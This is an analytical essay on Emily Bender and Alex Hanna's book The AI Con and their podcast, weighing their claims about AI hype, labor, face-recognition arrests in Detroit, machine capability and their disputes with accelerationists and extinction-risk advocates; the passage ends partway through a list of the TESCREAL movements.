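# Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's defense of AI ethics in The AI Con

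## The book, the podcast and the charge they answer

*The AI Con* is a 2025 book by the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. It is about "AI hype", their term for inflated claims that push people to buy, fund or accept automation sold as "AI". They have also criticized such claims since 2022 on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In both, they defend what is usually called AI ethics, which is research and advocacy on the harms that automated systems do to people now, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labor. Some technologists see that work as an obstacle to progress, and many US conservatives see it as a way of writing progressive politics into software. Bender and Hanna answer that the harms are already happening and that inflated claims help cause them.

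### Two researchers and a group chat

Bender is a professor at the University of Washington, where she directs a master's program in computational linguistics. She told Hendrix (2023), in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, that her research includes grammar engineering across many languages and computational semantics, the study of how computers can represent meaning, and that this work shapes her view of what understanding a language involves. Around the end of 2016 she also began working on the social effects of language technology. Her best-known publication, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), written with Timnit Gebru and two other co-authors, critiques ever larger language models. These models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text how likely words are to follow one another. A "stochastic parrot" strings words together by those patterns,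 without reference to their meaning.

Hanna worked on Google's Ethical AI team and is now director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. She first studied social media and social movements, then the datasets that companies and universities use to build AI. In 2023 she was writing a history of ImageNet, a vast collection of labeled photographs, from the perspective of the people who worked on it. The book's two main arguments follow fairly directly from Bender's and Hanna's careers. Bender supplies the case that the machines do not understand anything, and Hanna supplies much of the case about who does the work and who is harmed.

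Bender and Hanna met on Twitter in 2020, and Bender then joined a group that already included Hanna and was writing papers on how AI researchers handle data and measure success. One of these papers, led by Deborah Raji, borrows a *Sesame Street* story in which Grover visits a museum of everything and finds a door labeled "everything else", which opens onto the real world. The paper uses the story to mock the practice of treating benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI systems compete, as measures of general ability when they cover only a finite set of tasks.

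The group chats continued after the papers were finished. In one of them, in April 2022, Bender and Hanna were discussing with Gebru and Margaret Mitchell how to respond to long pieces of hype. Mitchell suggested the style of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television comedy whose characters talk over bad science fiction films. A few months later, before ChatGPT existed, Bender found a blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, "Can Machines Learn How to Behave?", with an estimated reading time of sixty minutes. Rebutting it in tweets would have been exhausting, so she and Hanna went through it live on the streaming site Twitch. They recall expecting to need about an hour, but needing a second session and then a third.

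### How an episode works

The hosts put a document on the screen, such as a research paper, a company announcement, a government plan or an executive's essay. They read from it aloud, stop to object, and often bring in a guest who knows the field it makes claims about. They also check its sources, in keeping with one of the show's taglines, a promise to "always read the footnotes". The last few minutes are "Fresh AI Hell", a quick run through smaller items, such as a LinkedIn post that proposed to improve Einstein's best-known equation by adding "+ AI" to it. 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)* takes its title from the hosts' own phrase for their method, which means mockery as a form of political action.

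Researchers do sometimes drop a citation after criticism. In 2023 Microsoft researchers published a paper announcing "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for machines as broadly capable as people. They cited a 1994 statement on intelligence, signed by 52 academics, that Hanna described to Hendrix as racist and as a defense of *The Bell Curve*, a book on IQ, class and race. The lead author got in touch, and the researchers removed the citation. Bender declined to credit the podcast for the change, because she had also complained on Twitter. Hanna thought the deletion missed the point, because the paper still relied on the idea of intelligence that the statement had supported.

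This approach is better for testing an argument on paper than for finding out what a machine can do. On the third birthday of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2025), a listener asked about the ICPC, the leading university programming contest. OpenAI's system had just solved all 12 problems, against 11 for the best human team, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Hanna said that she did not know the contest. She suspected that the training data held possible solutions, recalled that an earlier mathematics result had taken about 10,000 trials per problem, and then resorted to the general failings of benchmarks. But the contest sets new problems every year, and human teams practice on the old ones too. Bender gave a better reply, that nobody can measure progress toward "AGI" while leaving it undefined. That is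 true, but it does not change the fact that the system solved all 12 problems.

The hosts open each show by saying they look for the worst hype they can find. Examples chosen this way can show that bad claims exist and how they work, but not how common they are.

### From the stream to the book

Bender and Hanna wrote in late 2024, at what they took to be the height of a bubble, and say their primary goal is to inhibit the next one. The first of the seven chapters introduces AI hype and its history, and the second discusses the idea of thinking machines. The next three cover hype in paid work, in medicine and other social services, and in art, journalism and science. The sixth is about people who expect AI to save or destroy the world. The seventh, on resistance, includes questions to put to anyone proposing a system. On the birthday episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Hanna listed several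 for a newspaper programmer whose employer wanted "AI" for fear of missing out: what the system is for, what goes in and what should come out, how anyone will know that the output is correct, and whose labor and data it relies on.

The book enlarged the show's audience. By September 2025 the podcast had 250,000 downloads, about half of them from that year. The podcast's Fresh AI Hell segment consisted largely of terrible proposals early on, but Bender noticed that three years later more and more of the items were things people were already doing.

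Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 had reached 89 numbered episodes by late 2026. The 89th, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), is about leading Democrats who responded to an election-season backlash against data centers by moving closer to the tech industry and to advocates of "AI safety". Other autumn episodes covered technology for Indigenous languages, unions among tech workers, "AI coaches" in football, and, in *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), essays on superhuman AI by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. Bender and Hanna also write a newsletter with Decca Muldowney, the journalist who fact-checked the book. Its 2026 issues include one on a strike at the news organization ProPublica and one urging patients not to let doctors record them.

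### "AI" as a marketing term

Bender and Hanna first object to the term "AI", which they write "is a marketing term" and names no coherent set of technologies. Sellers use it when they stand to profit from the belief that a product resembles a human. Nobody sells calculators as AI, though they beat people at arithmetic.

The history gives this some support. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the phrase to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy and his co-authors needed one name for a mix of problems, including programming languages and artificial neurons, that would appeal to a funder and set them apart from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics. Later, when the phrase was out of fashion, companies sold speech recognition and machine translation without it. They started using it again in the 2010s, once deep learning, a method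 of finding patterns in very large amounts of data, was attracting money.

In place of "AI" the authors would have people speak of automation and ask what exactly a system automates. They distinguish five kinds:

- Decision-making: systems that help to set bail, approve loans, screen résumés or allot social benefits.
- Classification: sorting inputs into categories, whether to find all the photos of a grandmother or to match a frame of surveillance footage to a driver's license.
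- Recommendation: choosing what to show someone, as in a social media feed or Netflix's film suggestions, from that person's history or that of similar people.
- Transcription and translation: turning speech into text, one language into another, or a selfie into a cartoon.
- Text and image generation: ChatGPT, Gemini, DALL-E and the like. The authors call these synthetic media machines, and a large language model a "synthetic text extruding machine", a phrase meant to deny that it understands or intends anything.

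The list has a practical use. If photo software and a fluent chatbot count as one "intelligence", each makes the other seem more impressive, and officials may more readily trust a third product to decide who gets benefits. If the products are considered separately, trust in each depends on how well it does its own job. Bender and Hanna accept that some products meet this test, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the closest look.

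The list has aged less well as a description of the machines. Bender still maintained in January 2026 that the technologies under the label are separate, purpose-built systems. This is true of protein-structure prediction and face matching, but it is hard to reconcile with large language models, since one such model can translate, classify, write code and recommend. A June 2026 issue of Bender and Hanna's own newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, shows the overlap. It discusses Seattle's emergency line and raises the prospect of a language model deciding who needs an ambulance, which would mean using text generation to make decisions. The five kinds are therefore best read as five uses, each of which can go wrong in its own way. A word's value in marketing also doesn't prove that it refers to nothing. Bender grants that "artificial intelligence" is also the name of a research field, with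 conferences going back to 1969.

### What counts as hype

Bender and Hanna define hype as the aggrandizement of a person, product or technique that you "absolutely need to buy or invest in" early so that you don't miss out. It works through fear. Managers hear that competitors will pull ahead, teachers that their students will be unprepared, and students that others will get the jobs. Unlike ordinary sales talk, AI hype also draws on the old fantasy of sentient machines, and they think frightening versions of that fantasy sell the product as well as rosy ones do.

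In Bender and Hanna's account, hype leads to harm when somebody oversells a system, people use it for what they were told it could do, and someone gets hurt. In May 2023 a Texas professor pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. The output was yes, so he gave the whole class incomplete grades, and some seniors temporarily went without their diplomas. A chatbot has no record of what it wrote for other people, so he had misunderstood what kind of tool he was using. Correcting such misunderstandings is the most defensible part of Bender and Hanna's program, because it requires no view on how powerful AI will become.

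Calling a claim about AI "aggrandizement" requires a view of how powerful AI already is, because a claim is inflated only if it exceeds what the system can do. A promise that was hype in 2024 may be an accurate description two years later, so each charge of hype should be dated and checked against what the system could do at the time.

### The parties to the quarrel

Outsiders often confuse AI ethics with AI safety, which is research and advocacy on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Many supporters of AI safety worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Bender and Hanna call people who expect such a catastrophe "doomers", and people who expect powerful AI to bring abundance "boosters". They use both labels critically, to say that the two camps share the mistaken belief that such an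 AI is on its way. *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) combines the labels into a single adjective, "doomer-booster", for a film that interviews first one group and then the other.

Accelerationists, who often shorten "effective accelerationism" to "e/acc", are boosters who argue that developers should build AI as fast as possible because delay leads to deaths and slows growth. They make one form of the charge against AI ethics. In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed "tech ethics" among the enemies of progress. The other form comes from US conservatives, who hold that the critics have built progressive politics into AI systems. They call the result "woke AI", and President Donald Trump signed an executive order against it in 2025.

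The accelerationist and conservative complaints both accuse AI ethics of being ideology passing for expertise, but they are different. An accelerationist could accept every harm that Bender and Hanna report and still think that slowing down would be worse. The conservative complaint is about whose values a system favors, and it could be correct even if nothing had slowed the system's development.

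Judging Bender and Hanna's defense requires separating two meanings of "ideology." The word can mean any set of political values. Bender and Hanna, who make no claim to neutrality, have an ideology in this sense, as do Andreessen and Trump. It can also mean a belief that someone holds regardless of the evidence, and only this is a fault in a researcher. Much of the accusation's force comes from confusing the two, as if having politics proved that someone ignores facts. Whether Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a face-recognition match does not depend on the politics of the person who reports it, and a false statement about what a language model can do is still false when the person making it has good politics.

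Each side makes the second accusation against the other. Talking to Hendrix, Hanna called faith in AI "ideological", borrowing from the Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser, who held that institutions such as schools and churches spread the beliefs that sustain an economic order. She argued that this faith supports the enormous investments in the field. Bender said in the same conversation that opponents had begun to call her and Gebru "capability deniers", meaning people who refuse to see what is in front of them. Hanna's theory may explain why investors want to believe in AI, and a critic's politics may explain why she doubts it, but neither explanation shows who is right.

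## What they say AI ethics is about: labor, surveillance and hype

In their case for AI ethics, Bender and Hanna argue that automated systems are hurting identifiable people now, and that hype leads employers, hospitals, schools and police to accept those systems. They conclude that criticism should begin by asking who gets hurt and who makes money, rather than how intelligent the systems are or may become.

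Examples are enough to support the claim about present harm, and Bender and Hanna give many. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for someone suing an airline, filed a brief citing precedents he had found by querying ChatGPT. Some did not exist, and the court fined him and his co-counsel. *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the "current harms"*, technology journalist Wink's notes on the whole book, lists the Epic Sepsis Model, software meant to warn hospitals of a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed roughly two-thirds of cases and raised so many false alarms that staff grew tired of them.

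The link from hype to harm is weaker, because some of Bender and Hanna's stories don't fit their pattern of an oversold product that people trust too much. In August 2020, with exams canceled because of the pandemic, British students received A-level grades from an algorithm that took account of earlier results at their schools. The exam regulator had designed it, so no vendor was promising a thinking machine. In 2017 Israeli authorities arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, without checking with an Arabic speaker. The police trusted the software too much, but they were also already watching Palestinians' posts for signs of an attack. Hype makes such harms more likely, but some would happen without it.

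### Worse jobs rather than no jobs

Bender and Hanna's slogan about work is that in the vast majority of cases AI will not replace your job, but "it will make your job a lot shittier". This can happen even if the software doesn't work well. A manager who believes the sales pitch cuts staff or turns salaried posts into contract work, and the people who remain correct its output for less money.

The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike is one of the book's main examples. Writers feared that studios would generate a rough script and then hire someone at a lower rate to "rewrite" it. After 148 days, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which studios may not treat AI output as a writer's work, may not require writers to use AI, and must disclose any AI-generated material they give writers. The writers had enough bargaining power to win these terms without having to show that AI scripts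 would be bad.

Another group does the work that makes the products possible. In 2023 Billy Perrigo of TIME reported that a contractor for OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, in order to train a filter to detect them. Wink also notes that the book contrasts the roughly 50,000 crowdworkers who helped build ImageNet with the researchers who profited from it. Geoffrey Hinton and two students, whose deep learning system had excelled at classifying ImageNet's images, sold their company to Google for $44 million. Bender calls this hidden labor "ghost work" in her lecture slides, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), and counts it among the ways the industry dehumanizes people.

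By 2026 the hosts had applied the argument to layoffs. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Working 9 to Hype* (2026), they contend that executives who blame "AI innovation" for job cuts are distracting from job discrimination and "gig-ification". They cite a lawsuit alleging that Meta let AI decide whom to lay off. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *My Tech Workers Have Unionized* (2026) adds complaints from inside the industry about overwork and about AI tools that employers force on their staff. All this is plausible, but press releases can't show whether AI caused the cuts, because a company that wants to please investors has reason to credit AI even for cuts it would have made anyway.

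*Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025), Techtonic's page for a radio interview with them, links to a Futurism article on a large study and quotes its conclusion that AI "isn't even close to coming for everybody's jobs". The figures match those in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to matter, such as accounting, teaching and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average, and only 3–7% of that gain reached their pay. The effects on earnings and hours were close to zero.

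That supports the half of the slogan about replacement, at least up to 2024. It gives less support to the half about worse jobs, since a job can become duller, more closely watched or slightly easier while pay and hours stay the same. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had created new tasks for about 8% of workers, including some who didn't use chatbots themselves. Teachers, for instance, had to check whether students had used ChatGPT for their homework. Bender and Hanna have this kind of extra chore in mind, though it affected only a small minority of workers.

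In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after they allowed for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison can't fully isolate AI's effect, because interest rates rose in the same period and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. But it points to a kind of replacement that the slogan leaves out, in which young people never get a first job in an occupation such as programming.

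Both datasets also predate the strongest systems. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. People then judged whether a client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the next-best models in its comparison. The index measures ability rather than employment, and a model that fails on most projects can't yet take over a freelancer's whole business. Still, the difference between worse work and no work is smallest for freelancers, because their job is a series of commissions and clients can take each one elsewhere.

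In December 2025 Hanna and Bender published a forecast for 2026 in the Japanese edition of WIRED, which is listed on Bender's *Media* page. Its headline says that productivity gains from AI will end as an illusion. The Danish figures made that a reasonable bet, but the sixteenfold rise on the Remote Labor Index makes it look like a poor one, though large gains on a test can take years to appear in a country's output. Wink, who is sympathetic to Bender and Hanna, complains that they write with much the same confidence as the people they criticize. The complaint is fair when applied to what they say about jobs. "AI will make your job worse" is true in some workplaces, but the evidence does not support it as a forecast for nearly all of them.

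### Two arrests in Detroit

The surveillance argument is better supported because its main cases are things police have already done. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. Software had searched 49 million photos and matched his driver's license picture to a frame of security footage from an earlier theft. According to Bender and Hanna, the detectives did not admit the mistake until Williams held the printed frame next to his own face. In February 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff over a carjacking, although she was eight months pregnant and the woman in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Police held her for eleven hours, and she began having contractions in custody.

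In both cases a person confirmed the software's error. A security contractor who had watched the footage, but not the theft, picked Williams from a set of photos, and the carjacking victim picked Woodruff. These identifications weren't independent evidence, because the software searches for whoever most resembles the culprit, and the police then ask a witness whether that person resembles the culprit. If the real culprit isn't in the database, a better search finds an innocent person who looks more like the culprit, which makes the witness more likely to pick that person by mistake.

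Prosecutors dropped the charges against Woodruff about a month later, and she sued. Williams also sued, with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, and settled with Detroit in June 2024 for $300,000 and a change in the rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or go from a match to a photo lineup without other evidence. They also agreed to audit cases going back to 2017 in which they had used the technology to obtain arrest warrants. The lineup rule addresses the flaw that the two cases share, and adopting it didn't require better software.

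Wink records six questions that Bender and Hanna would ask about any system. The Detroit searches are a good test of how useful those questions are.

1. What is the system automating, and what goes in and comes out? A frame of video goes in, and a list of similar-looking people comes out. The detectives treated a list of resemblances as an identification.
2. Can anyone connect the input to the output? Partly. A clear picture of a face carries information about whose face it is, and a blurred one carries less. The book has a worse example, in which researchers at Harrisburg University announced in 2020 that they could predict "criminality" from a face with 80% accuracy. They withdrew the study after more than 1,000 experts condemned it. A face doesn't contain a record of crimes, so no amount of computing power could have rescued the idea.
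3. Do people describe the system as human? The usual name does so quietly. People recognize someone they know, whereas the software calculates how closely two images match.
4. How do people evaluate it? Bender and Hanna report that most known false matches involve Black people. That isn't an error rate, because it also depends on whom the police search for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested many such programs in 2019 and found that most produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, with little difference in some of the most accurate. Such tests measure the software, though, and not what a detective does with the list.
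5. Who benefits, who gets hurt, and what can they do about it? The vendor gets a contract and the police get a quick lead. Williams got a settlement more than four years after his arrest, with lawyers most people could not afford.
6. How did people develop it, and under what working conditions? For the Detroit searches, the more revealing issue is consent. People posed for those pictures to get a driver's license, and in doing so joined a permanent lineup.

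As Bender and Hanna intend, the questions move attention from the software's accuracy to the chain of people around it, where much of the fault in Detroit lay. The list omits a seventh question, which is how often the same decision goes wrong without the system. Mistaken eyewitnesses sent innocent people to prison long before face matching existed. A police force that replaced the software with an unaided witness might wrongly arrest fewer people or more, and the two Detroit stories don't show which.

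### Overselling and extruding text

Bender and Hanna's charge of hype includes a claim about sales and a claim about machines. The first is that companies promise more than their products deliver. Meta's Galactica, a language model for science, is a clear example. In November 2022 Meta advertised that it could summarize papers and solve math problems. The demonstration lasted three days, during which scientists shared examples of the falsehoods and fake citations Galactica produced. The advertisement was false at the time, even though the best models of 2026 do solve math problems.

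Bender draws a strong conclusion from the claim about machines behind the phrase "synthetic text extruding machine". In *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, The Student Life's report on a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, she says that when a model's output is correct "that is just by chance", and she compares using a model to consulting a Magic 8 Ball.

This is now very hard to defend. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. McBurnett (2026) recounts in *After the heroes* that no human has read all of it, but the Lean community certified it within a day. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, used Bender's phrase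 as a joke in his headline, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and then had to add a note for the many readers who took it literally and scolded him for insulting the machines.

A checker can filter out bad guesses, but good ones must turn up often enough to be found, and random guessing would never produce 17 million lines that pass. So although defenders of the phrase could credit the checker with the result, Claude's suggestions must have carried a great deal of information about which steps would be valid. "By chance" could also be read more mildly, to mean that nothing in the training aims at truth, so models produce true and false sentences in the same way. That was a fair description of models that had learned only to predict the next word. Developers have since also trained models on problems with checkable answers and rewarded the correct ones,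 so correctness now directly helps shape the output.

None of this proves that Claude understands mathematics. Bender has long argued that understanding requires a speaker who means something and connects words to a world outside the text. If so, a proof in Lean doesn't meet the requirement, however long it is. But understanding defined this way no longer predicts what the machines can do. In 2025 the Computer History Museum staged a debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck, lead author of the "sparks" paper, who had since moved to OpenAI. The museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) frames the issue as whether chatbots "really understand". A school board or a hospital deciding whether to buy one mostly needs to know how often it will be right on the work in question.

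Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the original paper, calls the paper's metaphor "an increasingly contested analogy" and points to updates on it that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell each published in 2026.

On their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, Bender and Hanna have treated AI's mathematical results mainly as a question of credit. In August 2026 their "Fresh AI Hell" segment included a *Scientific American* article in which experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over its latest mathematics. In September they featured a statement by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster about OpenAI "trying to take credit for his work", as the show notes put it. These complaints are serious and fit Bender and Hanna's wider theme of companies profiting from other people's labor, but they do not bear on whether the proofs are correct. The hosts recorded their episode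 about Democrats and the tech industry on November 16, four days before the Riemann announcement.

### If the machines are good

Other critics have begun to make a case that doesn't depend on the models being weak. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, keep the parrot metaphor but hold that the issue is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", not whether language models work. They argue that the displaced labor falls heavily on women. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede hold that a proof has to give people insight, and that the AI results do not. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician whom McBurnett quotes, says of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Not knowing why is a real loss, but redefining "proof" to exclude the result seems an odd response, since the theorem is just as true either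 way.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is the most useful example for Bender and Hanna. The association is wrong to doubt that anyone could confirm the proof, but its main argument assumes that the technology is powerful. It argues that programs that can do deep mathematics are "instruments of power" owned by a few companies, so they need democratic oversight. On this view, the criticism becomes more urgent with each new success.

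Much of the surveillance case also holds when the technology works. Better software would probably produce fewer false matches, and so fewer cases like those of Williams and Woodruff, but it would also let police accurately track anyone they wanted to. When police correctly identify someone and track them to a protest or a clinic, the objection has to be that nobody should hold that power without a warrant or a law. Bender and Hanna do object to surveillance itself, but their best-known examples are errors, which makes their case look more dependent on bad technology than it is.

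Bender and Hanna's claims about labor depend only partly on how capable AI is. Data workers in Kenya are paid just as little whether the model they help train is brilliant or useless, and the share of any gains that reaches workers' wages is just as low. But the prediction that jobs will survive in a worse form assumes that people will have to correct AI's mistakes. When Gulan (2026) asked Bender about regulation, she named rights in privacy, environmental protection and worker organizing. If AI stops needing human correction, organizing becomes more urgent but also harder. The Hollywood writers won their terms in 2023 by withholding scripts that the studios could not get any other way, and a union has much less to withhold if a model can do its members' work.

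## Their answer to accelerationists and to people who fear extinction

The same kind of technology that weakens a union's position might also find tumors and prevent car crashes. Marc Andreessen bases his case against AI ethics on that possibility in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which he posted on his venture capital firm's website in October 2023. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". His list of enemies includes both tech ethics and "existential risk", so he also opposes people who fear extinction.

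### A form of murder

The argument needs four steps:

1. AI will prevent deaths. Andreessen's examples include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.
2. Slowing AI down delays the systems that would prevent them.
3. People therefore die who would have lived, and the slowdown doesn't save enough others to make up for it.
4. Holding back a technology that would have saved someone is morally the same as killing them.

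The fourth step is the weakest. A regulator who keeps an untested drug off the market may cause deaths, but murder requires an intention to kill. The argument doesn't need this step, since avoidable deaths are a serious harm even if they aren't murder. The bigger problem is the word "any", because whether a slowdown leads to deaths depends on what it slows. Detroit's rule against arresting people on a face match alone, for example, did not delay any cancer treatment.

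Hanna criticized the manifesto in an April 2024 episode of the podcast, with Timnit Gebru as guest host in Bender's place. They recorded it on April 1 and opened by joking that their institute was going "all in on AI safety". They complained that Andreessen cites almost nothing and offers a reading list instead. He praises markets without mentioning the public money behind the early internet. He also treats a rise in average living standards as if everyone had shared in it, when the same centuries brought deadlier wars and more efficient ways of killing people.

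Most of this is fair. Hanna also objected to Andreessen's line that economists measure technological progress as productivity growth, because productivity is output relative to inputs and technology is only one influence on it. She is right about the definition, but economists use one version of the measure as a rough proxy for technology, so the line is more imprecise than wrong. The hosts handled another passage less well. In it, Andreessen calls innovation "inherently philanthropic" by a ratio of 50 to 1 and ends with "QED". They laughed at the "QED" but didn't discuss his source, the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. A better objection would have been that Nordhaus's figure doesn't show who gets the other 98%.

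They hardly touched the argument about deaths and did not answer the first three steps. Gebru took Andreessen's line about murder to refer to future digital people whom delay would prevent from existing. Hanna corrected her, saying he meant people AI could save now or soon, but still called it "fake murder," and they moved on to energy.

### Mammograms and robotaxis

Breast cancer screening is an easy case for Bender and Hanna. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026, The Lancet) reports a Swedish trial that randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software scored the scans for risk, and a second radiologist usually read only the riskiest. Radiologists with the software caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised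 no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the software group, though that difference could be due to chance.

Like the scan-reading aids that the book accepts, this tool does one defined job, and the researchers compared it with the usual way of doing that job. The trial gives some support to Andreessen's first step, since earlier detection should save some lives, although the researchers didn't report deaths. It doesn't support his claim about "any deceleration". Hospitals could have bought the software when the trial began in 2021, without waiting for the results. Hospitals that installed the Epic Sepsis Model did roughly that, and it missed most cases. Bender and Hanna would probably worry more about another result, a 44% cut in the number of readings. That would help hospitals that are short of radiologists, but others could use it to justify cutting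 posts.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is a harder case. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) relays the company's estimate that over about 271 million miles its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been. That works out at roughly 185 instead of 1,025. A company's figures about itself deserve suspicion, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found much the same pattern. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the institute's result as 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Hughes (2026) is more skeptical in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, because crash data on autonomous cars is much harder to sort through than data on human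 drivers. Waymo's 271 million miles are also too few to settle much about deaths, since human drivers would have had about three over that distance at the usual American rate of a little over one per 100 million miles.

Bender and Hanna object in the book that "driverless" taxis usually need help from remote drivers, another case of hidden labor. They also object on safety grounds. Eye magazine's review mentions the book's "gruesome statistics about self-driving cars". Hanna (2025), in *Fuck Waymo, Long Live KitKat*, written after a Waymo killed a popular shop cat in San Francisco, cites 888 collision reports filed with California's motor vehicle department. She doesn't say how many miles the cars drove or how often human drivers crash over the same distance, so the number can't show whether the cars are dangerous.

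Hanna's main objections are about power. Tech companies use the city as a testing ground without asking its residents, in neighborhoods that their well-paid staff have already made unaffordable, and nobody is held responsible for the damage. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Investigators found that its software made no allowance for jaywalkers, yet a prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability, and the backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Hanna calls that driver a "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the system.

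That objection would stand even if Waymo never hit anyone again. Hanna ends her essay at a shrine to the cat, near a flyer that read "WAYMO OUT". But if the cars left and their passengers went back to ordinary taxis, more people would probably get hurt, judging by the crash figures. This is Andreessen's argument without his charge of murder. Hanna could reply that better buses would prevent more injuries, or that the city should keep the cars and make the company liable. Either might be right, but she would have to count the injuries to show it, and she doesn't do that in the essay.

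### The same coin

Bender and Hanna begin their answer to people who fear extinction with what those people share with Andreessen. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) quote the central passage of the book's sixth chapter, which calls doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the technology will be autonomous, powerful and "ultimately beneficial, if we play our cards right".

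This is a good description of an executive who warns that AI could kill everyone and then raises money to build it. Richard Seymour argues in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) that insiders who talk of extinction are advertising their work as supremely important and in need of unprecedented investment.

Bender and Hanna's description fits poorly with people who want to stop AI development. The AI researcher David Krueger told a panel hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders in spring 2026 that extinction was the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, with today's technology. Krueger doesn't expect a benefit, and he would have little reason to warn a senator if he thought superintelligence was inevitable. He and Andreessen both believe such machines are possible, but they disagree about whether to build them.

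In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of that panel and paused them to object. Their guest, the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, made most of the case against an alliance. She said that progressives who dislike the tech industry see some "doomers" fighting the tech right and conclude that the enemy of their enemy is their friend. She added that effective altruists make this conclusion easier to reach by funding fellowships, think tanks and primary campaigns in Washington.

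The dispute over tactics reflects a disagreement about whether to start with the machine or with the people responsible for it. Maréchal pointed out that nobody debating nuclear weapons treats the bombs as agents, whereas Krueger and his colleagues put the danger in the machine and so excuse the people who build, sell and install it. Hanna would rather ask which critical systems people connect the software to, and who decided to do so. Bender also objected to the idea of a treaty like those on nuclear arms, because in those treaties governments made promises about their own conduct, while here they would be promising to control private companies. But governments regularly make promises of that kind. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, they agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals made by private companies.

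### Where a belief comes from

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres turn the charge of ideology back on the accusers with the acronym TESCREAL, for seven overlapping movements that they say drive the pursuit of general AI:

- Transhumanism: using technology to take people beyond their biological limits.
- Extropianism: a version of transhumanism from around the 1990s, devoted to boundless expansion.
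- Singularitarianism: the expectation of a "singularity", when machine intelligence takes off and transforms everything.
- Cosmism: spreading intelligence through space.
- Rationalism: here, an online community devoted to better reasoning and much concerned with AI.
- Effective altruism: trying to do the most good by calculating where effort and money achieve most.
- Longtermism: giving great moral weight to the enormous number of people who may live in the far future.

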